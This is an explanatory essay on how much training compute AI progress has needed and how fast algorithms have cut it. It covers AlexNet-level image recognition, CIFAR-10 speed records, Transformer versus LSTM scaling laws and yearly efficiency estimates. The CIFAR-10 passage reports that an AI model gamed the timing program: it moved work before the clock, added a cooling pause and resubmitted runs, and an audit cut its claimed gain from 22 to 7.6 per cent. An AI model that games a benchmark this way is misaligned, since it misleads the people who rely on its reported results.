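Unlike a language model, word2vec cannot estimate how likely a sentence is, because it produces only the vectors. The large Google model was not needed to discover the arithmetic, since earlier work had already found it in the vectors of a recurrent network, a type that reads text one word at a time. The recurrent network in the comparison had trained for about eight weeks on a single processor.

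#### Costly first, cheaper soon after

Neural Architecture Search used one network to propose the 12,800 candidate designs and adjusted that network according to their accuracy, so that it became more likely to propose good ones. The search used 800 GPUs for 28 days, or 537,600 GPU-hours. OpenAI estimated from the GPU time that the search took 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, about one and a half times the figure it got by counting operations.

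Smerity writes in *The compute and data moats are dead* that architecture search took 32,400 to 43,200 GPU-hours, and that "just over a year later" a successor took less than 16 hours on a single card. The larger figures match 450 cards running for three to four days, so they probably describe a later version of the search rather than the original. The successor, Efficient Neural Architecture Search, shares one set of weights among all the candidates, so each one doesn't have to be trained from scratch. It ran on a GTX 1080 Ti, which has a peak speed of about 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so the search took at most 6 × 10^17 FLOP. That is at least 3,000 times less than the original search and close to what AlexNet needed.

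This reduced the amount of arithmetic, whereas most of the saving in Smerity's other example, the move from Google's 16,000 cores to Stanford's three servers, came from the hardware. His rule of thumb that a consumer machine can do what took a cluster a year earlier mixes these two kinds of progress, and he calls it overly optimistic himself. He also grants that very large experiments often produce insights that less compute-intensive methods later use.

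His own experience is better evidence on whether a method that used less compute was available at the time. He worked on language models, and architecture search had beaten his results. He became convinced that he needed the same kind of hardware, went from one graphics card to 40, and lost months. Then, while improving a piece of tutorial code, he removed an unnecessary part of the model, and it beat all earlier results within hours on a single modest card. A team from DeepMind and the University of Oxford independently found many of the same improvements. For language modelling, at least, the large search had not been necessary even with the techniques of the day, although it had made them look inadequate.

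AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. To choose each move in self-play, the program ran its network many times to look ahead. Epoch AI's low figure probably leaves out this self-play and counts only the updates to the weights. Sevilla and colleagues cite cost estimates that support this, with AlphaGo Zero at $35 million and GPT-3 at about $4.6 million. Those estimates would make little sense if GPT-3 had used nearly 500 times as much compute.

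KataGo, a Go program from the trading firm Jane Street that also learned by playing against itself, came sixteen months later. Epoch AI lists its training compute at 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, 1/28 of its figure for AlphaGo Zero. The size of this reduction is uncertain because the two figures may not count the same parts of the training. DeepMind also never released AlphaGo Zero, so nobody could play the two programs against each other.

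#### GPT-3

GPT-3, a language model that can often take on a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, used 660,000 times AlexNet's compute and almost three times as much as the next-largest run of 2020. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had nearly the same design, a Transformer that predicts the next word. GPT-2 used 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, about 160 times less than GPT-3, and was much worse at learning from examples in its input. In most of the other cases the method was new, so it is hard to separate the effect of the idea from that of the hardware. The main change in GPT-3 was scale, so it is the strongest case in the table for the view that the compute had to come first.

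## How much less compute a fixed level of image recognition takes

Networks designed after 2012 can match AlexNet's accuracy with far less computation. In the best-known measurement, the computation needed had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019, counting only the arithmetic of the final training run. A statistical study of many networks suggests that it fell faster, though with a very wide margin of error.

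### Training until each network matches AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, fixed a level of accuracy and counted the operations that successive designs needed to reach it. The two OpenAI researchers first retrained AlexNet with publicly available code. After 90 passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the right category was among the network's five best guesses for 79.1 per cent of the test images. They then trained 15 other designs and noted how many passes each one took to do at least as well. With the factors that OpenAI had used for AlexNet, the count is

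FLOP to target = 6 × pairs per image × 1.28 million images × passes

| Network | Year | Pairs per image (billions) | Passes | FLOP to target | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 0.77 | 90 | 5.3 × 10^17 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 2014 | 7.98 | 12 | 7.4 × 10^17 | 0.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 2.00 | 8 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 3.86 | 8 | 2.4 × 10^17 | 2.2 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 0.57 | 11 | 4.8 × 10^16 | 11 |
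| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 0.14 | 24 | 2.6 × 10^16 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 0.14 | 20 | 2.2 × 10^16 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 0.39 | 4 | 1.2 × 10^16 | 44 |

(The paper labels its totals "teraflop/s-days", but the values only make sense in units of 10^15 multiply-and-add pairs.)

By this measure, the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months. That rate is based on the network that needed the least compute at each date, and many new designs needed more. VGG-11 took more compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, although its final accuracy was higher.

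The networks also saved compute in different ways. EfficientNet-b0 needs half as many operations per image as AlexNet and 1/22 as many passes. ShuffleNet v1 needs 5.5 times fewer operations per image than AlexNet and about a quarter as many passes.

Hernandez and Brown credit several ideas for the fall in compute. GoogLeNet and ShuffleNet leave out many of the connections between layers. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network during training to keep their average and spread similar, and its inventors reported that it cut the operations needed to reach one level of accuracy by a factor of 14. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which helps the error signal get through a deep network. ResNet-50 is larger than it needs to be to match AlexNet's accuracy, and shrinking it made it 2.1 times more efficient at that level. Hernandez and Brown did few experiments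 to separate these effects and warn that the gains may not simply multiply.

The 44-fold figure leaves out the compute for the automated architecture search that partly produced EfficientNet's design. The final run takes 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, and the original Neural Architecture Search of 2016 took about 160,000 times as much. EfficientNet used a different search, so this ratio only illustrates how large the omitted compute can be.

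### How firm the factor of 44 is

Part of the saving came from a change in the training schedule. Networks usually train with large steps at first and smaller ones later. AlexNet's schedule cut the step size by a factor of ten every 30 passes. With these abrupt cuts, many of the later networks reached the target on pass 31, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown used a gradual decline instead for every network except AlexNet, which often multiplied the measured saving by two to four. The change made no meaningful difference to final accuracy.

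The last third of AlexNet's training also added very little accuracy. The network had reached 78.8 per cent accuracy after 62 passes through the training data. If its designers had stopped there, the reduction in compute since AlexNet would have been 30-fold.

Other choices make the figure too low. Researchers tuned the later networks for their final accuracy rather than for reaching 79.1 per cent quickly. The retrained AlexNet probably also started from better initial weights than the original.

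The factor of 44 is measured from AlexNet onward, so it leaves out any compute AlexNet saved over earlier methods. A method from 2011 might have needed vastly more compute to reach the same accuracy. Hernandez and Brown suspect that such first demonstrations bring larger efficiency gains than the later savings do, perhaps 100-fold or more. This is plausible, but they did not measure it, and doing so would require scaling up older methods that might never reach AlexNet's accuracy.

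### Operations, hardware and dollars

Hernandez and Brown compare the 44 with an 11-fold gain from Moore's law over the same seven years. It is easy to take the 11 for a part of the 44, or for a rival estimate of the same thing. In fact the 44 is a fall in the number of operations, and the 11 is a rise in the number of operations that the same money buys, assuming a doubling every two years (2^3.5 ≈ 11). The two gains multiply:

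44 × 11 ≈ 480

The cost of training a network to AlexNet's accuracy should therefore have fallen by a factor of about 480 between 2012 and 2019. This assumes that the price of computing on graphics cards followed the original Moore's law and that newer networks used the hardware as fully as AlexNet did.

They also multiply the 25-fold algorithmic saving up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth that OpenAI had reported in the compute used by the largest training runs. This gives a 7.5 million-fold increase in "effective compute", the compute that 2012 methods would have needed to do as well. They call this estimate more speculative than the rest of the paper. With Epoch AI's lower estimate for AlphaGo Zero, training compute grew only 1,400-fold, and the increase in effective compute falls to 35,000-fold.

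DAWNBench, a Stanford competition, set a harder target of about 93 per cent accuracy, roughly what ResNet-50 achieves. It ranked entries by what it cost to train a network to that level on rented machines. Hernandez and Brown report that the price fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. They date the cheaper run to September 2017, but the Stanford DAWN leaderboard lists it under September 2018.

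The number of operations needed for this accuracy fell only tenfold over about four years, from ResNet to EfficientNet. The $12.60 run didn't benefit from that saving, because it trained a ResNet-50, a 2015 design, on one of Google's own AI chips. Lower rental prices, faster chips and fuller use of them probably explain much of the 184-fold fall in cost. The fall is smaller, 88-fold, when measured from Stanford's own first entry, which cost $1,112.64 in October 2017. By March 2020 a team at Alibaba had brought the price down to $7.43.

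### Easy targets and hard ones

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) argues that a result like the 44 depends on the target accuracy chosen. An old method can reach an easy target with a moderate amount of extra compute, so newer methods seem to add little. If the target is hard, the old method may need an enormous amount, and nearly all the progress seems to come from algorithms.

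They used the published results of 124 image networks instead of retraining a few. They left out later re-implementations and designs found by architecture search, and took at most three networks from any paper. To these results they fitted one formula for accuracy P, the share of test images for which the network's single best guess is right:

P ≈ σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute / AlexNet's compute)

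D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(training images / 1.28 million)

Here σ is again the sigmoid function, C measures how well the network is supplied with compute, and D measures how well it is supplied with data. Because the formula multiplies the two factors, a shortage of either limits accuracy. For AlexNet, all the terms after the constants are zero, so the formula gives 0.71 × 0.86 = 61 per cent, close to the 63 per cent it reached.

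One year of progress adds 0.159 to C, the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. The compute needed to keep C constant therefore halves about every eight months. To measure the uncertainty, Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamples of their data. The average halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months.

That interval is extremely wide. Over seven years, a halving time of 8.95 months reduces the compute needed by a factor of 670, but the factor is 10 at the slow end of the interval and 13 million at the fast end. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months lies well inside the interval, so the two estimates are consistent.

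The formula also gives implausibly large compute requirements for hard targets. With ImageNet's 1.28 million images and the methods of 2012, D stays at 1.783, which caps accuracy at 86 per cent however much compute the network gets. By the fitted values, a 2012 method would need about 100,000 times AlexNet's compute to reach 80 per cent and about 450 million times to reach 84 per cent. No data set contains runs anywhere near that size made with 2012 methods, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn against trusting the formula far outside the range of its data.

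Their estimates of the halving time at different targets are:

| Target (accuracy of the single best guess) | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months |
| 70% | 7.46 months |
| 80% | 6.71 months |
| 84% | 5.35 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months |

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the choice of accuracy target can change the answer by a factor of ten. This is true across the whole table, but nearly all of the change comes in the last row. The halving time shortens by only a month between the 60 and 80 per cent targets. Hernandez and Brown also found little difference between ordinary targets, with a halving time of 17 months at ResNet-50's accuracy and 16 at AlexNet's.

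The choice of target therefore can't explain most of the gap between the two studies, although Erdil and Besiroglu give it as their first reason. At a target close to AlexNet's accuracy, their formula still gives less than eight months, half of what Hernandez and Brown measured. Erdil and Besiroglu's second reason is that retrained networks all run on modern software, which hides software improvements. But better software mostly makes the same operations run faster, so it would affect only the networks whose compute they estimated from running time. Chance and the different selection of networks may explain much of the gap.

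### Dividing the credit

Later networks usually differed from AlexNet in methods, compute and data. The credit each of the three gets for the improvement depends on the order in which the changes enter the formula, because extra compute helps a network more when it also has enough data. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore averaged the results over all six orders, a technique from game theory known as Shapley values.

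| From AlexNet to | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | none |
| ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |

ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 learned from the same 1.28 million images as AlexNet, so data doesn't explain their improvement over it. ViT-H/14, a later network based on the Transformer, trained on a much larger collection. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarises the results across all the pairs in the study: algorithms account for 25 to 70 per cent of the improvement, compute for 30 to 55 per cent and data for 10 to 30 per cent. Most of the algorithmic share came from using compute better rather than learning more from each image. Algorithms mattered most in the early years and compute in the later ones.

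These shares describe the accuracy of networks that researchers chose to build, so they don't show that the same accuracy required that much compute. Even when compute accounts for a third of a network's improvement, a later design can be just as accurate and far smaller.

### A network from 1989 with the methods of 2022

Karpathy (2022), in *Deep Neural Nets*, tried the reverse experiment and kept an old network's size fixed to see how much better it could become. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a network of 9,760 weights to read handwritten digits. It learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels and misread 102 of 2,007 test images. The original images are probably lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST to the same size and drew equally large sets from them. He then updated the training step by step:

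| Cumulative change | Passes | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 method, rebuilt | 23 | 82 |
| Error measure now standard for classification | 23 | 87 |
| Newer rule for adjusting the weights | 23 | 72 |
| Shifting the images by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified units | 80 | 32 |

The errors fell by about 60 per cent with the same number of training images and about the same network. Erdil and Besiroglu cite this as a gain without additional compute, but the number of passes through the training images rose from 23 to 80. At 64,000 multiply-and-add pairs per image, that raised training compute from about 6 × 10^10 FLOP to about 2 × 10^11. Karpathy points out that the longer training would have taken almost 12 days on the original workstation, instead of three.

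Karpathy found that extra passes over the training data did not substantially improve the old method by themselves. Shifted images and dropout make the training data more varied, and the network needs more passes to benefit from the added variety.

Another run gives a rough idea of how much compute the newer methods saved. Karpathy trained the old method on about 50,000 images for 100 passes, using 30 times its original compute, and it still made 54 errors. The updated method made 43 errors after 60 passes over the small set, with less than a tenth of that compute. This is one small network on an easy task, and Karpathy doesn't report using a separate set of images to choose among the changes, so the test results may be slightly better than they would be on new images.

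Some newer ideas did not help at this size. A tiny Transformer with about as many weights and operations as the 1989 design could not match it. Karpathy expected further gains to need a larger network, and therefore a faster computer than anyone had in 1989.

Computer speed improved far more than the error rate did. The reproduction of the 1989 training run took 90 seconds on a laptop, about 3,000 times faster than the original run on a workstation, with the same number of passes through the training data.

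### Training records up to 2026

CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs on which K-means reached 79.6 per cent in 2011, later became a benchmark for training speed. The usual goal is to train a network to 94 per cent accuracy as fast as possible. When DAWNBench's CIFAR-10 contest closed in April 2018, the fastest entry on a single graphics card took 341 seconds, according to Cambridge Network's *sets new deep learning standard*. The cheapest run described in fast.ai's *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018) cost $0.26.

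David Page, an engineer at the company Myrtle, then cut the time to 79 seconds on one Nvidia V100 card. Lambda's *ResNet9* calls this a 16-fold improvement in "FLOPs efficiency" over an earlier winner, which had used eight such cards for more than twice as long. That figure compares GPU time, so it doesn't show how far the number of operations fell.

Later records used the newer Nvidia A100. The hlb-CIFAR10 project, whose documentation Ecosyste.ms reproduces, went from 18.1 seconds to 6.3. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) roughly halved that time, and a later version took 2.59 seconds. A program from Hiverge took 1.98 seconds. Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, set the latest record of 1.83 seconds in a test by Fulcrum, described in *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026).

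Training on one card was thus about 187 times faster in 2026 than in April 2018. Part of the speedup came from better cards, but on the A100 alone the time fell about tenfold, from 18.1 seconds to 1.83. If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, the record run costs about a tenth of a cent.

Jordan's figures make it possible to separate arithmetic from speed. In *cifar10 airbench*, he compares his method with the standard training of a common network, ResNet-18, at 96 per cent accuracy:

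| | Time | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 training | 7 minutes | 3.2 × 10^16 |
| Jordan's method | 27.3 seconds | 3.1 × 10^15 |

The time fell by a factor of 15 and the number of operations by a factor of 10. The other factor of 1.5 came from the card doing more operations per second. Most of the saving came from needing fewer operations, unlike in the move from Google's cluster to three servers.

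The 2.59-second run to 94 per cent took 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP. That is about ten times what the K-means system of 2011 used to compute its features for the training images, but the resulting network makes less than a third as many errors. Slightly higher accuracy takes much longer to reach, however. In 2024 Jordan's runs took 3.29 seconds to reach 94 per cent, 10.4 to reach 95 and 46.3 to reach 96, so 96 per cent took 14 times as long as 94.

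Fable's improvement came from training first on images shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, then 28 by 28, and finally on the full 32 by 32. The early steps take less compute, which more than makes up for the slightly longer training the method requires. Researchers had long used the idea on ImageNet, but none of the public record-setting programs for CIFAR-10 did.

Fulcrum's timing program initially measured a 22 per cent improvement by Fable, but an audit reduced this to 7.6 per cent. Fable had moved some of the work to before the clock started and had added a 60-second pause to let the card cool. In other runs it submitted the same program repeatedly to try to get a faster machine. Records measured in seconds are easy to distort in these ways, which is another reason to count operations instead.

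The record also excludes the compute used to find it. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. If every token took one pass through a network of 10 billion weights, at 2 FLOP per weight, an attempt that reached this limit would have used 2 × 10^18 FLOP, several thousand times as much as the training run it was meant to shorten.

### The face detector's own task

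All of these measurements concern networks that learn from labelled images. No published series appears to track the compute needed to match the Google network's face unit, which learned without labels. To produce one, researchers would have to train later methods on similar video frames, pick the best unit in the same way, and stop each run when that unit matched Google's.

The two Stanford systems come closest, but they are only about a year apart from the original. Their tests also differed from Google's, and neither Stanford paper reports how soon its detector reached Google's level.

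Even a perfect modern measurement would leave the size of the fall in compute uncertain, because the estimate for the Google network spans a factor of more than 30. The factor of 44 from AlexNet's task can't be assumed to apply here either. Several ideas behind it, such as batch normalisation and residual connections, could also help a network that learns without labels, but how much compute they would save in finding faces is unknown.

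## Language models and savings that depend on scale

The 44-fold saving on AlexNet's task applies to a single level of accuracy. A new method can save little compute in a small training run and a great deal in a large one. Experiments on small language models suggest that the Transformer follows this pattern, and that much of the fall since 2012 in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance came from using a few ideas at ever larger scale. If so, the savings depended partly on growing compute budgets.

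### Two methods with different slopes

A language model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 10 per cent has a loss of 2.3, and better models have lower losses. A scaling law describes how the loss L falls as training compute C grows:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate A and the exponent α from a series of training runs. The larger α is, the faster the rest of the loss shrinks.

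The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match it. If both methods have the same α, this factor is the same at every scale. Suppose instead that α is 0.05 for the old method and 0.10 for the new one, and that with 10^15 FLOP both have a loss of 4 above E. (These numbers are invented.)

| Compute with the new method (FLOP) | Loss above E | Compute the old method needs (FLOP) | Gain |
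|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 4.0 | 10^15 | 1 |
| 10^17 | 2.5 | 10^19 | 100 |
| 10^19 | 1.6 | 10^23 | 10,000 |

A scale-dependent innovation is a change whose savings depend on how much compute is used for training. For example, a laboratory limited to 10^15 FLOP has no reason to adopt a method that reduces compute by a factor of 10,000 for a laboratory training with 10^19 FLOP, if the method saves nothing at the smaller scale.

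### Less than tenfold on a small model

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which methods were responsible. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million weights, changed one feature at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which takes a Transformer about 10^15 FLOP.

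| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the weights, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal codes for word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the step size | under 1.05 |

When the team reverted four features at once to get something close to the Transformer of 2017, the modern version was only 1.33 times more efficient, although multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55. This is probably because the parts of a modern network work well together, so an old part reduces efficiency more among new parts than it did in its original setting. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to many runs, while individual runs gave 2.7.

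The team also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the recurrent design that most language modellers used before 2017, and found a combined gain of a factor of 7.9. Estimates from other studies add a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, up to 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Together these factors multiply to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

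### The Transformer's growing lead

To see whether larger runs could supply the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. All of them learned from the same collection of web text, and the team tuned the step size separately for each design. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics cards. With E set to 1.9, the fitted scaling laws were:

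| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with the features of 2017 | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The move from the LSTM to the Transformer changed the scaling exponent considerably, while the features added since 2017 barely changed it. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, and 29 times more efficient at a loss of 4.4. By the fitted exponents, the compute an LSTM needs to match the 2017 Transformer grows as C^(0.089/0.067), or about C^1.33, where C is the Transformer's compute. Every tenfold increase in C therefore roughly doubles the Transformer's efficiency advantage.

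The team then extended these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023. The total gain over the LSTM at that scale comes to 3,360:

| Source | Factor | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a Transformer sized by the advice of 2020 | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the factors multiply. By this measure, two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the total. "Everything else" consists of the 1.33 measured above and the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models.

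### Model size against data

The factor of 3.7 comes from a formula and not from training runs. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget can have a larger model or more data but not both. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow about equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla on that basis. They also fitted a formula for the loss:

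L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the 2020 rule gives a model of about 50 billion weights trained on 43 billion tokens of text, and the formula puts its loss at 2.22. The Chinchilla rule gives 5.8 billion weights and 370 billion tokens, for a loss of 2.12. Under the Chinchilla rule, reaching a loss of 2.22 would take 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, 3.7 times less. By the same formulas, the two rules do equally well at 10^19 FLOP, but at 10^23 FLOP the 2020 rule takes about 7 times as much compute as the Chinchilla rule to reach the same loss.

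This saving corrects a mistake made in 2020. It counts as progress only if developers had followed the earlier advice, and for many models nobody knows whether they had. It also doesn't raise the total. A well-balanced Transformer of the 2017 type is about 1,300 times more efficient than the LSTM at this scale, and that factor is the product of the 352 and the 3.7. The whole result therefore depends on how the LSTM and the Transformer compare at large scale.

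### What a small laboratory would have gained

A laboratory that kept training with 10^15 FLOP from 2012 to 2023 would have gained a factor of 7.9 from the tested methods, or about 1.2 a year. Laboratories whose budgets grew with the leading models gained a factor of 3,360, or 2.1 a year. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20. Moore's law provides a factor of 32 in ten years, so a small laboratory would have gained more from cheaper chips than from better algorithms.

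The yearly rate of efficiency gain then depends partly on how fast compute budgets grow. The compute used by notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, which increased the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM even in years when nobody improved the Transformer. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers becomes about 63 per cent more efficient a year when measured against LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2. A figure such as "threefold a year" therefore means little unless the baseline method is stated.

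However, the Transformer's advantage was visible at small scale. At 10^15 FLOP it was a factor of 8, which is large enough to notice. A small laboratory would have seen that the Transformer was better, but not how much its advantage would grow.

### Eight orders of magnitude beyond the data

The LSTMs in these experiments used at most about 10^17 FLOP each. To match a balanced Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, an LSTM would need 1,300 times as much, or 1.7 × 10^25. This estimate assumes that the straight line for LSTMs holds for eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest run, and nobody has trained an LSTM with anywhere near that much compute.

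Small errors in the exponents can greatly change the total over such a long extrapolation. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses an earlier version of the study, in which the total was over 20,000 at 10^23 FLOP. The larger budget explains about a factor of two of the roughly sixfold difference from 3,360, so changes to the experiments probably explain the remaining factor of three.

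Better tuning of LSTMs might also flatten the trend, since researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. In a similar case, they long thought plain gradient descent was much worse than newer rules for training Transformers, until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap with the right settings. The team did check some choices, and found that LSTMs with two layers did worse than those with one and that dropout raised the loss of a small LSTM from 5.9 to 6.5.

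There is good evidence that the Transformer's lead grew from 8-fold to 29-fold within the tested range, and a 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs. The figure of 3,360 is much less certain, but the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for more than half of the total on a logarithmic scale when the team varied the exponents.

### Three-fold, six-fold or sixty-fold a year

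*Algorithmic progress in language models* gives the best-known yearly figure. Using hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023, it estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year. Its formula assumes that the quality of methods depends only on the date, so all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill later argued that this assumption could seriously bias the result, and Epoch AI calls the objection potentially devastating for its own estimate.

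Loss is also not what users care about, and most tests of useful skills last only a year or two before models score near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from families of models that differed in size but not in method, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability thus fell by e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year.

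Only twelve models, all from Meta's Llama series, determine k. Using only the four Llama 2 models would give a fourfold fall, and using only the four Llama 3.1 models would give a twentyfold one. The formula also uses the same k for old and new methods, which is valid only if no innovation depends on scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say they had too little data to test it.

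The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, the researcher tracked the least compute that had been enough to reach it so far. Between 2023 and 2025, this amount fell 16-fold a year at the median score and nearly 60-fold a year in a weighted average. As a check, the researcher compared two Chinese models released seven and a half months apart, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer one used about a tenth of the compute and did better.

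The rates for individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000 a year. The highest rate came from a score that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach, using a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with an estimated fraction of the compute, but this does not mean that training became ten times more efficient in a week. After a critic objected that Grok 3 and one large Llama model were driving the result, the researcher removed both. The average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic conceded the point. Other objections remain. Newer models may have been trained with these tests in mind, and many of them do better partly because they use more compute on each answer, which the training total leaves out.

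### Why catching up costs less

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is about how much compute it takes to match an existing capability. How fast better methods improve the leading models is a different question. Answering it requires knowing how well an older method would have done with much more compute, and usually nobody has tested this.

The most direct advantage that later developers have is distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the performance of Google's language model BERT and took 3 per cent of the compute to train. But it depended on BERT, so a developer starting from nothing would have needed 103 per cent of BERT's training compute. Researchers usually count only the 3 per cent and report a saving of more than thirtyfold. Developers can also use an existing model to write or select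 training text for other models.

Latecomers also know that the result is possible, and often roughly how to get it, as the Stanford team did when it repeated Google's experiment. The first developer to reach a level of performance may have used more compute than necessary to get there early. Fast catch-up is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone could have reached that level first with less compute.

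### Better data

Neither distillation nor the Transformer fully explains recent progress. Epoch AI's best guess for progress across all training is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would bring a millionfold improvement, although both are Transformers with broadly similar designs. More carefully chosen training text may explain much of the difference. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) describes 2022 to 2024 as largely a period of scaling up models and data, and sees bigger changes in design only since then.

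In the newest experiment, reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the effects of newer text and newer training recipes separately. They took one public recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, newer text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 15 (1.57 a year), far less than the 44 that multiplying the two would give. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments also found a combined saving smaller than the product of the separate ones.

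This result may not carry over to leading models. Patel and Han suggest that careful selection of training text helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for useless text, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. If so, better data would save proportionally less compute as models grow. Changes to the training recipe might matter more in large runs, since many were meant to keep training stable in networks too large for the older methods. Such changes may make a large run possible even if they save no compute in a small one.

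Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from its successes, can also depend on scale. A weak model almost never succeeds, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Millidge attributes the recent success of this training partly to the models it starts from, which had become good enough to earn some reward.

The yearly estimates measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute |
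|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Fixed loss, 2012 to 2023 | 3 (1.5 to 64) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Tested methods, extrapolated along growing budgets | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Fixed capability, without distilled models | 6 (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Cheapest match for an existing capability | 16 to 60 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 (2 to 50) |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data at 10^19 FLOP | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) |

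Close agreement between such figures can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, with halving times of 6, 7½ and 8 months. One is for training compute, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is based on the price of using open models.

### The GPT-2 speed contest

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), a public contest, shows how much methods can improve while the scale stays small. Contestants try to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 cards. The target matches Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. Contestants may change almost anything except the training text, so the records can't be due to better data.

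| Date | Minutes | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's reproduction |
| June 2024 | 31.4 | Tuned step size, rotary position codes |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new rule for adjusting the weights |
| Mid-October 2024 | 15.2 | Improved Muon, new activation function, some weights starting at zero |
| Early November 2024 | 8.2 | Extra connections that skip layers |
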